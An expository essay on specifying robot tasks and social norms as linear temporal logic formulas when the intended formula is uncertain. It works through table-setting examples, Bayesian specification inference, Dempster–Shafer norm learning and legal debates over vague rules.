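# Specifying an agent's goals and norms when it is uncertain which one is intended

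## Writing tasks and norms as formulas

An artificial agent that works for people, such as a household robot, needs a specification, which is a statement of what behaviour counts as doing its task acceptably. Many researchers write specifications as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. LTL can also express norms, which are a group's shared rules about what conduct is permitted. Often the agent has to infer the formula from demonstrations, an instruction in words or the way other people behave, and this evidence usually fits several formulas. One response is to keep all the candidates and give each a probability of being the one people meant.

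Suppose a robot is learning to set a table, and in every demonstration a person has put the plate down before the bowl. That order could be a rule, either because the bowl stands on the plate or because the household thinks it proper. It could also be a coincidence, perhaps because the plates are in the nearer cupboard. If the robot mistakes a coincidence for a rule, it will wait needlessly to place the bowl while the plates are in the dishwasher, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will do something its owners object to. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, raise the same doubt about dishes and cutlery, and argue that an ideal learner would take both possibilities into account while it does the task.

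### Propositions, traces and operators

The raw state of the robot's world consists of numbers, such as joint angles, camera pixel values and object positions. LTL formulas refer instead to propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. Two are enough here: *Plate*, "the plate is on the table", and *Bowl*, "the bowl is on the table". A labelling function uses the raw state to determine whether each proposition is true, for instance by checking whether the plate's position lies within the edges of the table. A trace records which propositions were true at each step of an episode.

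The designer's choice of propositions limits what the formulas can express. With only *Plate* and *Bowl*, no formula can distinguish a clean bowl from a dirty one. The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a review of the field, starts a new step whenever a proposition changes its value, but notes that other researchers sample the values at fixed intervals. The two conventions produce traces of different lengths for the same dinner, and "at the next step" means something different in each.

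On top of the propositions LTL has the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and operators for time. In the standard definitions, as given by Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, they work like this, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true at that step or a later one, and φ is true at every step from the present one up to, but not including, the step where ψ is true.
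- F φ ("eventually") is true at a step if φ is true then or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true at a step if φ is true then and at every later step.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Next" and "until" are the only temporal operators needed, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

The two readings of the table-setting demonstrations now look like this:

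- the plate-first formula: F *Bowl* ∧ (¬*Bowl* U *Plate*)
- the bowl formula: F *Bowl*

The plate-first formula requires that the bowl eventually reach the table and that it stay off the table until the plate is there. The bowl formula requires only that the bowl eventually reach the table. Three short traces show how to check the formulas. LTL is defined over traces that never end, so we assume that nothing changes after step 2.

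| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | F *Bowl* | ¬*Bowl* U *Plate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | nothing | *Plate* | *Plate*, *Bowl* | true | true |
| Bowl, then plate | nothing | *Bowl* | *Plate*, *Bowl* | true | false |
| Plate only | nothing | *Plate* | *Plate* | false | true |

If the plate goes down and then the bowl, *Plate* becomes true at step 1 and *Bowl* at step 2. F *Bowl* is therefore true, and so is the "until" part, because *Bowl* is false at the only step before *Plate* becomes true. The trace satisfies both candidates. If the bowl goes down first, F *Bowl* is again true, but the "until" part is false because *Bowl* is true at step 1, before *Plate* becomes true at step 2. This trace satisfies only the bowl formula. If the plate goes down but the bowl never does, the "until" part is true but F *Bowl* is false, so the trace satisfies neither candidate.

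Under the definition of "until", a robot that brings the plate and bowl together on a tray satisfies the plate-first formula, because *Bowl* has to be false only at the steps before *Plate* becomes true. The plate-first formula also requires a plate, because φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true. The bowl formula does not mention a plate, so a bowl alone on the table satisfies it.

The plate-first formula includes F *Bowl*, so every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the bowl formula. Only a trace like "bowl, then plate" separates the two, and a competent teacher who follows the plate-first rule never produces one, so the robot has to judge from how often the plate comes first. A teacher with no preference who chose the order by coin toss would put the plate first ten times in a row about once in a thousand tries.

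### Why the current state is not enough

Most methods for planning under uncertainty start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action in each state, and a reward, which in the simplest version is a number attached to each state. The model uses probabilities because actions can fail. In Shah and colleagues' simulated table-setting task, for example, an attempt to place an object succeeded 80% of the time. The planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible on average. This kind of reward is called Markovian because it depends only on the present state.

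If dishes stay where the robot puts them, a Markovian reward can enforce the plate-first order. Every way of getting the order wrong passes through a state with a bowl and no plate on the table, and a large penalty on that state is enough to deter it. But suppose a guest may carry dishes away. On one evening, the robot sets down the plate, the guest takes it, the robot sets down the bowl, and the guest takes that too (nothing, *Plate*, nothing, *Bowl*, nothing). On another evening, the bowl comes first (nothing, *Bowl*, nothing, *Plate*, nothing). The plate-first formula is true of the first evening and false of the second. Yet both evenings contain the same states, each the same number of times, so their total rewards are equal whatever numbers the designer attaches to the states.

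Attaching the numbers to moves between states does not help, since the moves are also the same. Many planners discount later rewards, counting them for less, and this does break the tie. But then the total depends on how soon things happen, and neither formula is about speed.

This problem can be solved by giving the robot a memory. For the plate-first formula, it must track four stages: no dish has appeared yet; the plate came first and the bowl is still to come; the task is complete; the order is broken. Once the stage is part of the state, a reward on the present state works again, say +1 for reaching completion and −1 for breaking the order. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use a general version of this method. They start from a labelled MDP (an MDP with propositions and a labelling function added) without a reward. An algorithm then translates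 the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step. The planner runs the automaton alongside the MDP, and the agent's choice at each step depends on the state of both.

### Obligations and prohibitions

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried their method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares a few rooms with a person. Its norms include an obligation, a norm that requires something, and a prohibition, a norm that forbids something:

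- Keep all rooms clean: G *roomsClean*
- Do not get damaged: G ¬*robotDamaged*

The two have the same form and differ only in the proposition under the G. Other norms need a condition, such as "do not talk to people while they are speaking". For a single person, Kasenberg and Scheutz's formula for this norm reduces to G (¬*robotTalks* U ¬*personTalks*). If the person is silent, the "until" part is true immediately and the robot may talk. If the person is speaking, the robot has to stay quiet until the person stops. Strictly, though, the formula is false if the person never stops, even if the robot stays quiet throughout.

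Small choices of this kind are hard to get right by hand. In the vacuum-cleaning simulation, the person makes messes at random, so a single spill that no robot could have prevented makes G *roomsClean* false for the whole episode. G F *roomsClean*, "at every point, the rooms will be clean then or later", is a weaker duty that a diligent robot could fulfil. The position of a "not" matters just as much. Tumova and colleagues describe an office robot that must stay off a floor with an epoxy coating, which should be written G ¬*epoxy*. Their worked example has ¬G *epoxy*, which a robot could satisfy by being off the epoxy floor just once.

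None of these formulas contains a symbol for "ought". Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has an operator for it, but Kasenberg and Scheutz don't use it and instead treat every norm on the agent's list as binding. This keeps the mathematics simple, but an LTL formula only describes a pattern of conduct, so something outside the formula has to determine whether the pattern is binding. For example, ¬*Bowl* U *Plate* is equally true of a household with a rule about plates and one with only a habit. The scheme also has no formulas for bare permissions, because a permission rules out no trace, so an act is permitted if no norm on the list excludes it.

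### From checking programs to weighing formulas

The logic of time began in philosophy. Vardi (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, credits its modern form to Arthur Prior, a philosopher occupied with free will and foreknowledge, whose 1957 book *Time and Modality* had operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". Hans Kamp added "until" and its mirror image "since" in a 1968 dissertation. Pnueli (1977) brought the logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Until then, people usually defined a program's correctness by the output it should have produced by the time it stopped. An operating system is meant to keep running, so Pnueli proposed conditions on its whole course, such as that the system eventually grants every request. The 1977 paper mentions robots once, in a list of systems that its general framework covers. It used only the operators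 F and G; according to Vardi, "next" and "until" joined them later.

Roboticists took up the suggestion in the 2000s. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, used program-checking tools to find a step-by-step plan that satisfies a given formula, then turned the plan into continuous motion guaranteed to satisfy the same formula. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, automatically generated controllers that let a robot react to what its sensors detect during tasks such as search and rescue.

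The approach is now well established. Recent applications in the review by Tumova and colleagues include rearranging objects, scooping soup and wiping, and researchers have combined temporal logic with reinforcement learning and with robots that run on large language models. For tasks that involve distances or deadlines, they often use signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles continuous quantities and explicit time intervals. The amount of computation required remains an obstacle, because the automaton for a formula can grow exponentially with the formula's length, though in practice it is usually much smaller. Differences between the robot's model and the real world are another obstacle. The review has a long chapter on uncertainty, but nearly all of it concerns physical matters such as noisy sensors, ocean currents and the way objects bounce off each other, and the formula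 itself is mostly assumed to be known.

Between 2018 and 2020 a group at MIT dropped that assumption. They started from the idea that people find it hard to write a sound and complete formula, and that human apprentices can often tell whether someone has done a job correctly long before they can do it themselves. The group's 2018 method, developed further in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), infers probable formulas from demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then used the result of such an inference as the input to planning. The robot receives a belief over formulas, meaning a finite set of candidates, each with a probability of being the true specification. One of their examples uses a pair with the same shape as the plate-first formula and the bowl formula, plus a place that the agent must always avoid. It gives the ordered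 version a probability of 0.3 and the unordered version 0.7. A trace either satisfies a single formula or does not, but success under a belief over several formulas can be defined in more than one way, and Shah and colleagues define it in four ways.

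## What a belief over formulas says, and what it leaves out

A belief over formulas covers a finite list of candidates, which Shah and colleagues call the belief's support. The probabilities add up to 1, which rests on the strong assumption that people meant exactly one formula on the list.

Suppose the table-setting robot assigns probability 0.3 to the plate-first formula and 0.7 to the bowl formula. The 0.7 is the probability that the household wants a bowl on the table and has no further requirement. To find the probability of a single requirement, the robot adds the probabilities of all the candidate formulas that include it. This gives 0.3 for the order and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 for the bowl, which both formulas require.

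The 0.3 also doesn't mean that the household wants the plate first on three evenings out of ten, a custom that neither formula would describe. Nor does it measure how much the order matters. A robot may be only 5% sure that a household bans peanuts, but if the ban exists, the reason may be a child with a dangerous allergy. The belief doesn't include how much harm breaking a rule would do, so the designer has to specify that separately.

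Shah and colleagues add two conditions. The robot must know the labelling function, so it always knows which propositions are true. Each formula must also split into a part that a finite trace can confirm, such as "the bowl reaches the table", and a part that a finite trace can refute, such as "the robot never gets damaged" (either part may be missing). This excludes the vacuum-cleaning robot's weaker duty, G F *roomsClean*, because no finite trace can confirm or refute that the rooms will always become clean again.

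### Other things a robot can be unsure of

A robot can know which formula people meant and still not know where things are. Taheri and Aksaray (2025), in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, consider a drone that has to visit region 1 and then region 2 without knowing where either is. It starts with a map that gives each cell a probability of belonging to each region. When a cell comes within range of the drone's sensors, its probabilities become 1 or 0, and the drone plans again. The household equivalent is a robot that knows the plate goes first but not which cupboard holds the plates. It can find them by opening cupboards, but it could not learn that way whether the order matters.

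A robot may also be in the right place and misread what is there. Recent work on this problem uses reward machines, which are finite automata that track progress on a task and give reward according to their current state, much like the four-stage memory for the plate-first formula. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot knows its task but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so it doesn't know whether the proposition *gold* is true.

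Suppose the robot gives a cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding gold, its confidence that it has found some rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and keeps climbing, even though digging again can't change whether the cell has gold. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a robot with this flaw kept digging in the same cell, and a cleaning robot in a simulated kitchen often stayed in the foyer while it grew more confident that the chores were done. A method that estimated progress directly from the whole history avoided the error and did about as well as a robot with access to the true labels.

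Even an accurate sensor can often be wrong when it fires, if what it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, and a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Correct detections have a probability of 0.99 × 2/108, or about 0.018, and false alarms 0.01 × 106/108, or about 0.010, so when the sensor fires, the chance of coffee is only about 0.65. The agent also had to learn the reward machine from such readings, so it was unsure about the task as well. It worked with a single machine at a time and learned a new one when an episode did not seem to fit, whereas a belief over formulas would have kept several candidates. It still performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines.

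In inverse reward design, the robot is unsure about numbers. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice tests it on terrain without lava and does not think of lava at all. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the one Alice intended. If *w\** stands for the true weights on the different kinds of terrain and *w* for the weights that Alice wrote down, the model is:

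P(*w* given *w\**) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of a robot that follows *w* on the training terrain)

The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. No route on the training terrain touches lava, so the true weight on lava doesn't affect this expression, and Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. As far as the robot knows, lava could be harmless or disastrous, so a cautious planner goes around it. In the simulations, the cautious planner avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally drove through it.

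A belief of this kind ranges over a continuum of weights, which allow trade-offs such as crossing a little grass to take a much shorter route. An LTL formula allows none, since a trace either satisfies it or does not. But as Shah and colleagues point out, inverse reward design handles only rewards that depend on the present state, and no such reward can ensure that the plate is placed first if a guest may carry dishes away.

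### Separate probabilities and intervals

If a household may or may not have each of ten norms, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a full belief assigns a probability to every one. Storing a separate probability for each norm takes only ten numbers, but this loses any link between norms, such as the likelihood that a household with a rule about plates also has one about forks.

A probability of 0.5 can mean that there is no evidence or that the evidence is evenly split. A robot might assign 0.5 to "people may eat on the bus" after hearing nothing about it, or after hearing ten people say yes and ten say no. Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory, represents these two cases differently. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, used it for a system that learns norms from English sentences. They also liked that it needs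 no prior, because they saw no clear way to obtain one for social norms.

Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a complete list of mutually exclusive answers, in this case that a behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the single answers, but Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign part of that total, called mass, to a set of answers without dividing it further. In Olson and Forbus's example, a child sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor and notices that nobody objects. Throwing shells there is either obligatory or optional, and the child has no basis for choosing, so the mass goes to the set containing both answers. Mass on the entire list represents plain ignorance.

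Any set of answers then has an interval. The lower end is the total mass wholly inside the set, which the theory calls "belief" (a narrower sense than in "belief over formulas"). The upper end, called "plausibility", is 1 minus the mass wholly outside the set. With no evidence, all the mass is on the entire list and the interval is [0, 1].

Olson and Forbus's system assigns 0.9 to the status that a sentence expresses and leaves 0.1 on the entire list, since it never trusts a speaker completely. In their example, a bus driver tells the system that it may eat on the bus, which it takes to mean "optional". A behaviour is permissible if it is either obligatory or optional, so the interval for "permissible" is now [0.9, 1]. Then a friend says that it should not eat on the bus. Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies each mass from the driver by each mass from the friend:

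- "Optional" and "impermissible" contradict each other, so the rule discards 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- "Optional" from the driver and the friend's uncommitted mass give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to "optional".
- The driver's uncommitted mass and "impermissible" from the friend give 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to "impermissible".
- The two uncommitted masses leave 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the entire list.

What survives adds up to 0.19, and dividing by 0.19 restores the total to 1. "Optional" and "impermissible" now have about 0.474 each, and the entire list has 0.053. The interval for "permissible" runs from 0.474 to 1 − 0.474 = 0.526. Three more remarks follow in the example, and the same arithmetic gives these results:

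| Latest evidence | Status it expresses | Interval for "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | [0, 1] |
| driver: may eat | optional | [0.90, 1] |
| friend: should not eat | impermissible | [0.47, 0.53] |
| second friend: do not eat | impermissible | [0.08, 0.09] |
| stranger: should eat | obligatory | [0.15, 0.16] |
| sign: can eat | optional | [0.519, 0.524] |

The first and last intervals both have their midpoint near 0.5, but one is as wide as possible and the other is almost a point. This difference has little effect on learning. If another person now said "you may", the lower end would rise to 0.90 from complete ignorance and to 0.91 from the disagreement between the driver and the first friend. The difference matters more for choosing what to do next. The robot can ask anyone if it has no evidence, but if the evidence is mixed, it should suspect that its list is missing something,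 perhaps because the rule differs between city buses and coaches, or that the speakers disagree, which is a different problem from uncertainty about one norm.

The last interval is also narrower than five contradictory remarks justify. By that point Dempster's rule has discarded 99.8% of the combined mass as contradictory and scaled up the remaining 0.2%. The width of the interval is the uncommitted mass after this rescaling, which is about 0.005 here and would have been 0.00001 if the five remarks had agreed. Contradiction therefore widens the interval, but it is still only about a twentieth as wide as after the driver's remark alone.

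Olson and Forbus tested their system on 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that did not. Half of the norm sentences were about what people should do and half about what they actually do, because the system records the two separately. It can learn both that stealing is impermissible and that people sometimes steal. It recognised all 100 norm sentences and wrongly found norms in 4 of the others, for an F1 score of 0.98 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). It then answered all 94 test questions correctly, but these mostly checked whether it could return what it had been told. Where training sentences conflicted, Olson and Forbus asked only about a broader category that covered both. For instance, after learning that one "can" and that one "should" eat in the kitchen, the system had to answer only that eating there is permissible. Every sentence put its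 mass of 0.9 on a single status, so the test never used the theory's ability to leave mass on a pair of statuses.

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried intervals on a Pepper robot. They borrowed the notation from Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, where a norm consists of an action, a context, a status such as "permissible", and an interval. Ayub and Wagner drove Pepper through ten places on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place it could ask up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether one of its six actions, such as walking, listening or talking quietly, was permissible there. The experimenter typed the answers.

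Pepper ended up with intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of action and type of place. Of these, 18 were [0, 0] or [1, 1], because a single answer made the robot completely certain. This gives up the main advantage of an interval, that it can stay wide while there is little evidence. For talking quietly in a library, the first answer was "no" and the second "yes", and the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Dempster's rule could not have produced this result, because two fully certain answers that contradict each other leave no mass, and the rule would divide by zero. Other combinations ended at [0.5, 1], presumably from a "yes" followed by a "no", since there were only two places of each type. Under Dempster's rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Ayub and Wagner's study shows that a robot can collect norms quickly by asking, at about ten seconds for three questions,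 but they left acting on the norms to future work, so the study does not test whether intervals lead to better conduct.

### When the intended rule is not on the list

Suppose the household's real rule is that a bowl must never stand on the bare table: F *Bowl* ∧ G (*Bowl* → *Plate*). Anyone who follows this rule has a plate on the table by the time the bowl arrives, so every demonstration fits the plate-first formula. If the robot's only candidates are the plate-first formula and the bowl formula, it will become more certain of plate-first as it sees more demonstrations. Now suppose a guest removes the plate before the bowl arrives. The robot puts the bowl on the bare table, because the plate-first formula requires only that the plate was there earlier. Both candidates allow this, so the robot calculates that the probability of a mistake is zero.

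More evidence of the same kind would not help, because a formula missing from the list has probability zero, which Bayesian updating cannot raise. A demonstration that violated every candidate formula would at least show that the list is incomplete, but nobody in this household will give one. Dempster–Shafer intervals have the same weakness, since mass on the entire list means only that the robot does not know which listed formula is right.

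Inverse reward design handles unforeseen situations better than a belief over LTL formulas does, because its hypotheses cover things the designer never thought about. In the simpler tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot had a lava detector and was uncertain only about the weight on lava. In the harder tests, the designer had built no lava detector and the robot worked from raw sensor features, yet it still avoided the lava. A robot that reasons about LTL formulas has no such raw features to use, because its designer has already reduced the raw state to a fixed set of propositions. The designer can reserve some probability for "none of these", which gives the planner a reason to be careful or to ask, but no formula to follow.

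### When nobody has decided

Vague words cause a different problem. If the instruction is to put the spoon near the bowl, 5 centimetres is near and a metre is not, but 25 centimetres is unclear, and the labelling function still has to return true or false. The methods for noisy labels from Li and colleagues and Parac and colleagues don't address this, because both assume that each proposition is either true or false and that the robot just can't tell which. With a vague word, the robot may not know whether the spoon is near even after measuring the distance to the millimetre.

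The designer could represent this doubt in the list of formulas, with one candidate for a limit of 10 centimetres, another for 20 and another for 30. That works if the speaker has a limit in mind, but most people who say "near" probably do not.

Philosophers of law have argued about such cases at least since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule against vehicles in a park. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty". Fuller replied that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. For example, an ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but few people would want the rule to keep it away from someone who has collapsed in the park.

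Hart went further in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that lawmakers' aims are partly unsettled too, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. His example is a toy car with an electric motor. When the lawmakers banned vehicles, they chose peace and quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles. They did not weigh peace and quiet against the pleasure of children with toy cars, because the question had not come up. When it does, they will have to choose, and their aim will not cover the case until they have done so.

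The toy car case differs from ordinary ignorance of what someone wants, because there is no answer yet for a probability to describe. In the same chapter, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy may wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he may put the hat back on inside. The father may have clear views on both, in which case the boy just doesn't know them, and a probability describes the boy's uncertainty well.

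LTL makes the difficulty worse, because a formula is true or false of every possible trace, including those with trays, thieving guests and power cuts. Nobody has considered all of these traces, and many formulas fit the views a person does have but differ on the rest. The premise that people meant exactly one formula is therefore almost always false if taken literally. It is harmless as long as all the formulas that fit the person's views agree about tonight's dinner.

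Defenders of the belief can reply that the probability concerns what the speaker would endorse if asked. On this reading, 0.3 is the chance that the household would choose the plate-first formula if presented with the cases that separate the candidates, so nobody needs to have decided in advance. The number can also be tested, because across many households to which robots assign 0.3, about three in ten should endorse the rule. The answer is often easy to predict. A household that has never thought about trays will almost certainly say that a tray is fine, just as law and custom fill many gaps in contracts with terms that the parties never wrote down.

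The reply fails when the answer depends on how and when someone asks. The household may endorse a strict rule just after a bowl has scratched the table, but may dismiss it on a rushed evening. If Hart is right, we should expect this, because the household is making a choice rather than reporting an earlier one. There is then no single answer to what it "would endorse if asked". The robot's wording could also affect the answer. "Should I always put the plate first?" invites a yes, so a robot that asked this way could make its favoured candidate true by asking.

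People are also better at judging cases than formulas. The household can say whether a tray is acceptable, but it would struggle to say whether it endorses ¬*Bowl* U *Plate*. Its answers about a series of cases may fit none of the candidate formulas. A group's norm may have no single speaker to ask, and the group's members may disagree.

Some aims never become a rule. Hart thought that rules work well where one easily recognised feature nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, or where people mainly need a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Elsewhere the law uses flexible standards such as "due care" or a "fair rate", because the right balance between competing interests varies too much from case to case. Hart wrote that there is no uniquely correct fair rate to find, only a reasonable compromise. A belief over formulas suits an instruction like "Put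 the plate down first", which is close to a rule of the road. "Be careful with the good glasses" is closer to due care. If someone asked the household about it every evening, the answers would depend on how late dinner was and who was coming, and they might never fit a formula.

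## Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Many instructions amount to a rule, and people often find it easier to show the rule than to state it. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) present a method for inferring the rule, called Bayesian specification inference. The robot starts with a set of candidate formulas and a prior probability for each. It multiplies each prior by the formula's likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrations if people meant that formula, and then rescales the products to sum to 1. The results are the posterior, the robot's updated belief over the formulas.

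### A template for the candidates

LTL has infinitely many formulas, so Shah and colleagues consider only those that join clauses of three kinds with "and":

- "Always" clauses, such as G *handsClear*, where *handsClear* means that nobody's hands are too close to the centrepiece.
- "Eventually" clauses, such as *needBowl* → F *Bowl*. If tonight's meal calls for a bowl, the bowl must reach the table.
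- Ordering clauses, such as *needPlate* → (¬*Bowl* U *Plate*). If the meal calls for a plate, the bowl must stay off the table until the plate is there.

On an evening when both dishes are needed, the last two clauses together make up the plate-first formula. The designer supplies the propositions and the labelling function, so the robot only has to work out which clauses belong in the formula. A sequence needs an ordering clause for every pair of items, including pairs that aren't adjacent, so "large plate, small plate, bowl" needs three clauses.

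The template leaves some rules out. For example, the rule that a bowl must never stand on the bare table is a candidate only if the designer listed *Bowl* → *Plate* among the conditions that might have to hold throughout. The set of candidate formulas is still large. With eight objects and one hazard, there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 ways to choose the "always" and "eventually" clauses, and each of these can be combined with any permitted ordering.

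### Priors over orderings

For the first two kinds of clause the prior is a series of weighted coin tosses, which includes each possible clause with probability 0.8. Orderings are harder, because the clauses must not contradict each other. Shah and colleagues wrote three small random programs that always produce a consistent ordering:

- The single-chain prior shuffles all the objects and requires exactly that sequence.
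- The chains prior also shuffles them, but after each object it starts a new chain with probability 0.3. Order matters within a chain and not between chains.
- The forest prior builds trees, in which an object must come before everything that branches off below it. It adds the objects one at a time. A new object joins an existing tree with a weight equal to the tree's size, or starts a tree of its own with a weight of 5.

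With eight objects, the chains prior covers about 200 million formulas and the forest prior about 2.4 billion. The single-chain prior gives probability zero to any task that leaves some of the order open, and no evidence can change that. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked why the three priors could not be merged by giving each a probability of one third (NeurIPS, 2018). The demonstrations could then be used to infer which kind of ordering the task has.

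The choice of prior matters even with two dishes. Under the chains prior, the dishes are ordered with probability 0.7, so "plate before bowl" has probability 0.35 and no order has probability 0.3. Under the forest prior, the second dish joins the first one's tree with probability 1/6, so "plate before bowl" has probability 1/12 and no order has probability 5/6, making no order ten times as likely as the stricter rule.

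### The size principle

Suppose the prior odds favour the bowl formula over the plate-first formula by 8 to 1, and the robot then watches someone put down a plate and then a bowl. Both formulas fit this demonstration. But the bowl formula also permits the opposite order, so if it were the whole specification, the order observed would be something of a coincidence. The size principle, which Shah and colleagues took from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who described it in 2000, quantifies this coincidence.

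Imagine a teacher who picks at random from all the traces that satisfy the intended formula. If *K* traces satisfy it, each has a probability of 1/*K*, so a formula that permits fewer traces gives a higher probability to each one. Finding *K* exactly would require a model of everything that can happen in the kitchen. Shah and colleagues use a shortcut instead. A formula with *N* clauses has 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and they treat these as equally likely. Only one of them, with every clause true, satisfies the formula. Out of *M* possible traces, then, *M*/2ᴺ satisfy it, and each has a probability of 2ᴺ/*M*. Since *M* is the same for all formulas, it cancels out of any comparison:

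P(trace given φ) ∝ 2ᴺ if the trace satisfies φ, and ε if it does not

Here ε is a small allowance for demonstrations that go wrong. The plate-first formula has two clauses and the bowl formula has one, so each demonstration that fits both multiplies the odds by 2²/2¹ = 2:

| Demonstrations that fit both | Odds, plate-first to bowl | Probability of plate-first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 0.11 |
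| 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 128 to 1 | 0.99 |

Suppose that on the sixth evening the person puts the bowl down first. If ε were zero, this would permanently rule out the plate-first formula, even if the person had only been distracted. Shah and colleagues set ε so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels four that satisfy it. In this example, each satisfying demonstration doubles the odds, so the counterexample divides them by 2⁴ = 16. They fall from 4 to 1 in favour of the formula to 4 to 1 against it, and four more plate-first evenings would restore them.

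The shortcut is least accurate for long sequences, where the likelihood overstates the evidence. Three dishes in a fixed order take three clauses, which give a factor of 2³ = 8 per demonstration, but there are only six possible orders, so the factor should be 6. For eight dishes, the clauses give a factor of 2²⁸, about 268 million, but there are only 40,320 possible orders.

Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that leaves out the size principle and gives 1 − ε to every formula that fits and ε to every formula that doesn't. With it, the odds in the table would stay at 1 to 8 no matter how many times the plate came first.

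### Sampling the posterior

Two billion formulas are too many to score one at a time, so the robot samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler proposes random changes to the current formula and is more likely to accept a change that leads to a higher posterior probability. In the long run, it visits each formula in proportion to that probability. Shah and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, discarded the first 100, and used each formula's share of the rest as its probability. This gives a planner the finite list of formulas it needs, but any formula the sampler did not visit gets zero probability. Inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty.

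### How well it worked

In the simulated tests, an agent moved around a plane with several places to visit and five threats to avoid, and the threats moved between demonstrations. Shah and colleagues knew the true formula, so they could score each inferred formula by its similarity to the true one. This score is the number of clauses the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either.

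In the first scenario the agent visited four places in a fixed order. The likelihood based on the size principle came closer to the complete formula than the one without it, which favoured simple formulas that imposed few constraints. The posterior also narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated, but only with the size principle. The forest prior did better than the chains prior when there were few demonstrations, but after 30 it had still not recovered the exact formula, whereas the chains prior did so with a larger training set. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards longer chains in the forest prior. The published settings don't obviously support that explanation, since the chains prior imposes an order on a pair of objects more often than the forest prior does.

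The second scenario had five places to visit, three in a fixed order, and the third had five places to visit in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates in the second scenario and was the most probable in the third, under both priors. A rival method that searched through progressively longer formulas found none of the temporal structure with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours with five clauses.

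In the test with real people, six participants gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The eight pieces included plates, a bowl, cutlery, a glass and a mug, and the pieces required depended on the meal. Motion capture tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification required participants to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, put every required piece in its marked position, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

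With the chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable candidates. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra clause requiring the fork to be placed before the spoon. Nobody had asked for that order, but only four of the 71 demonstrations violated it.

Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% in both domains, but this score doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. The true dinner formula has 12 clauses (one "always", eight "eventually" and three for the order). Adding the fork rule gives a similarity of 12/13, and leaving out the clause about the centrepiece gives 11/12, both about 92%. The first mistake would make a robot wait for a fork now and then, while the second might make it knock over the candles.

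One NeurIPS reviewer welcomed the combination of Bayesian learning and temporal logic, particularly its ability to learn from good examples alone. Others thought the tasks were too simple to show that the method would scale, and one objected that the results came from a single run and that the method depended on high-quality demonstrations.

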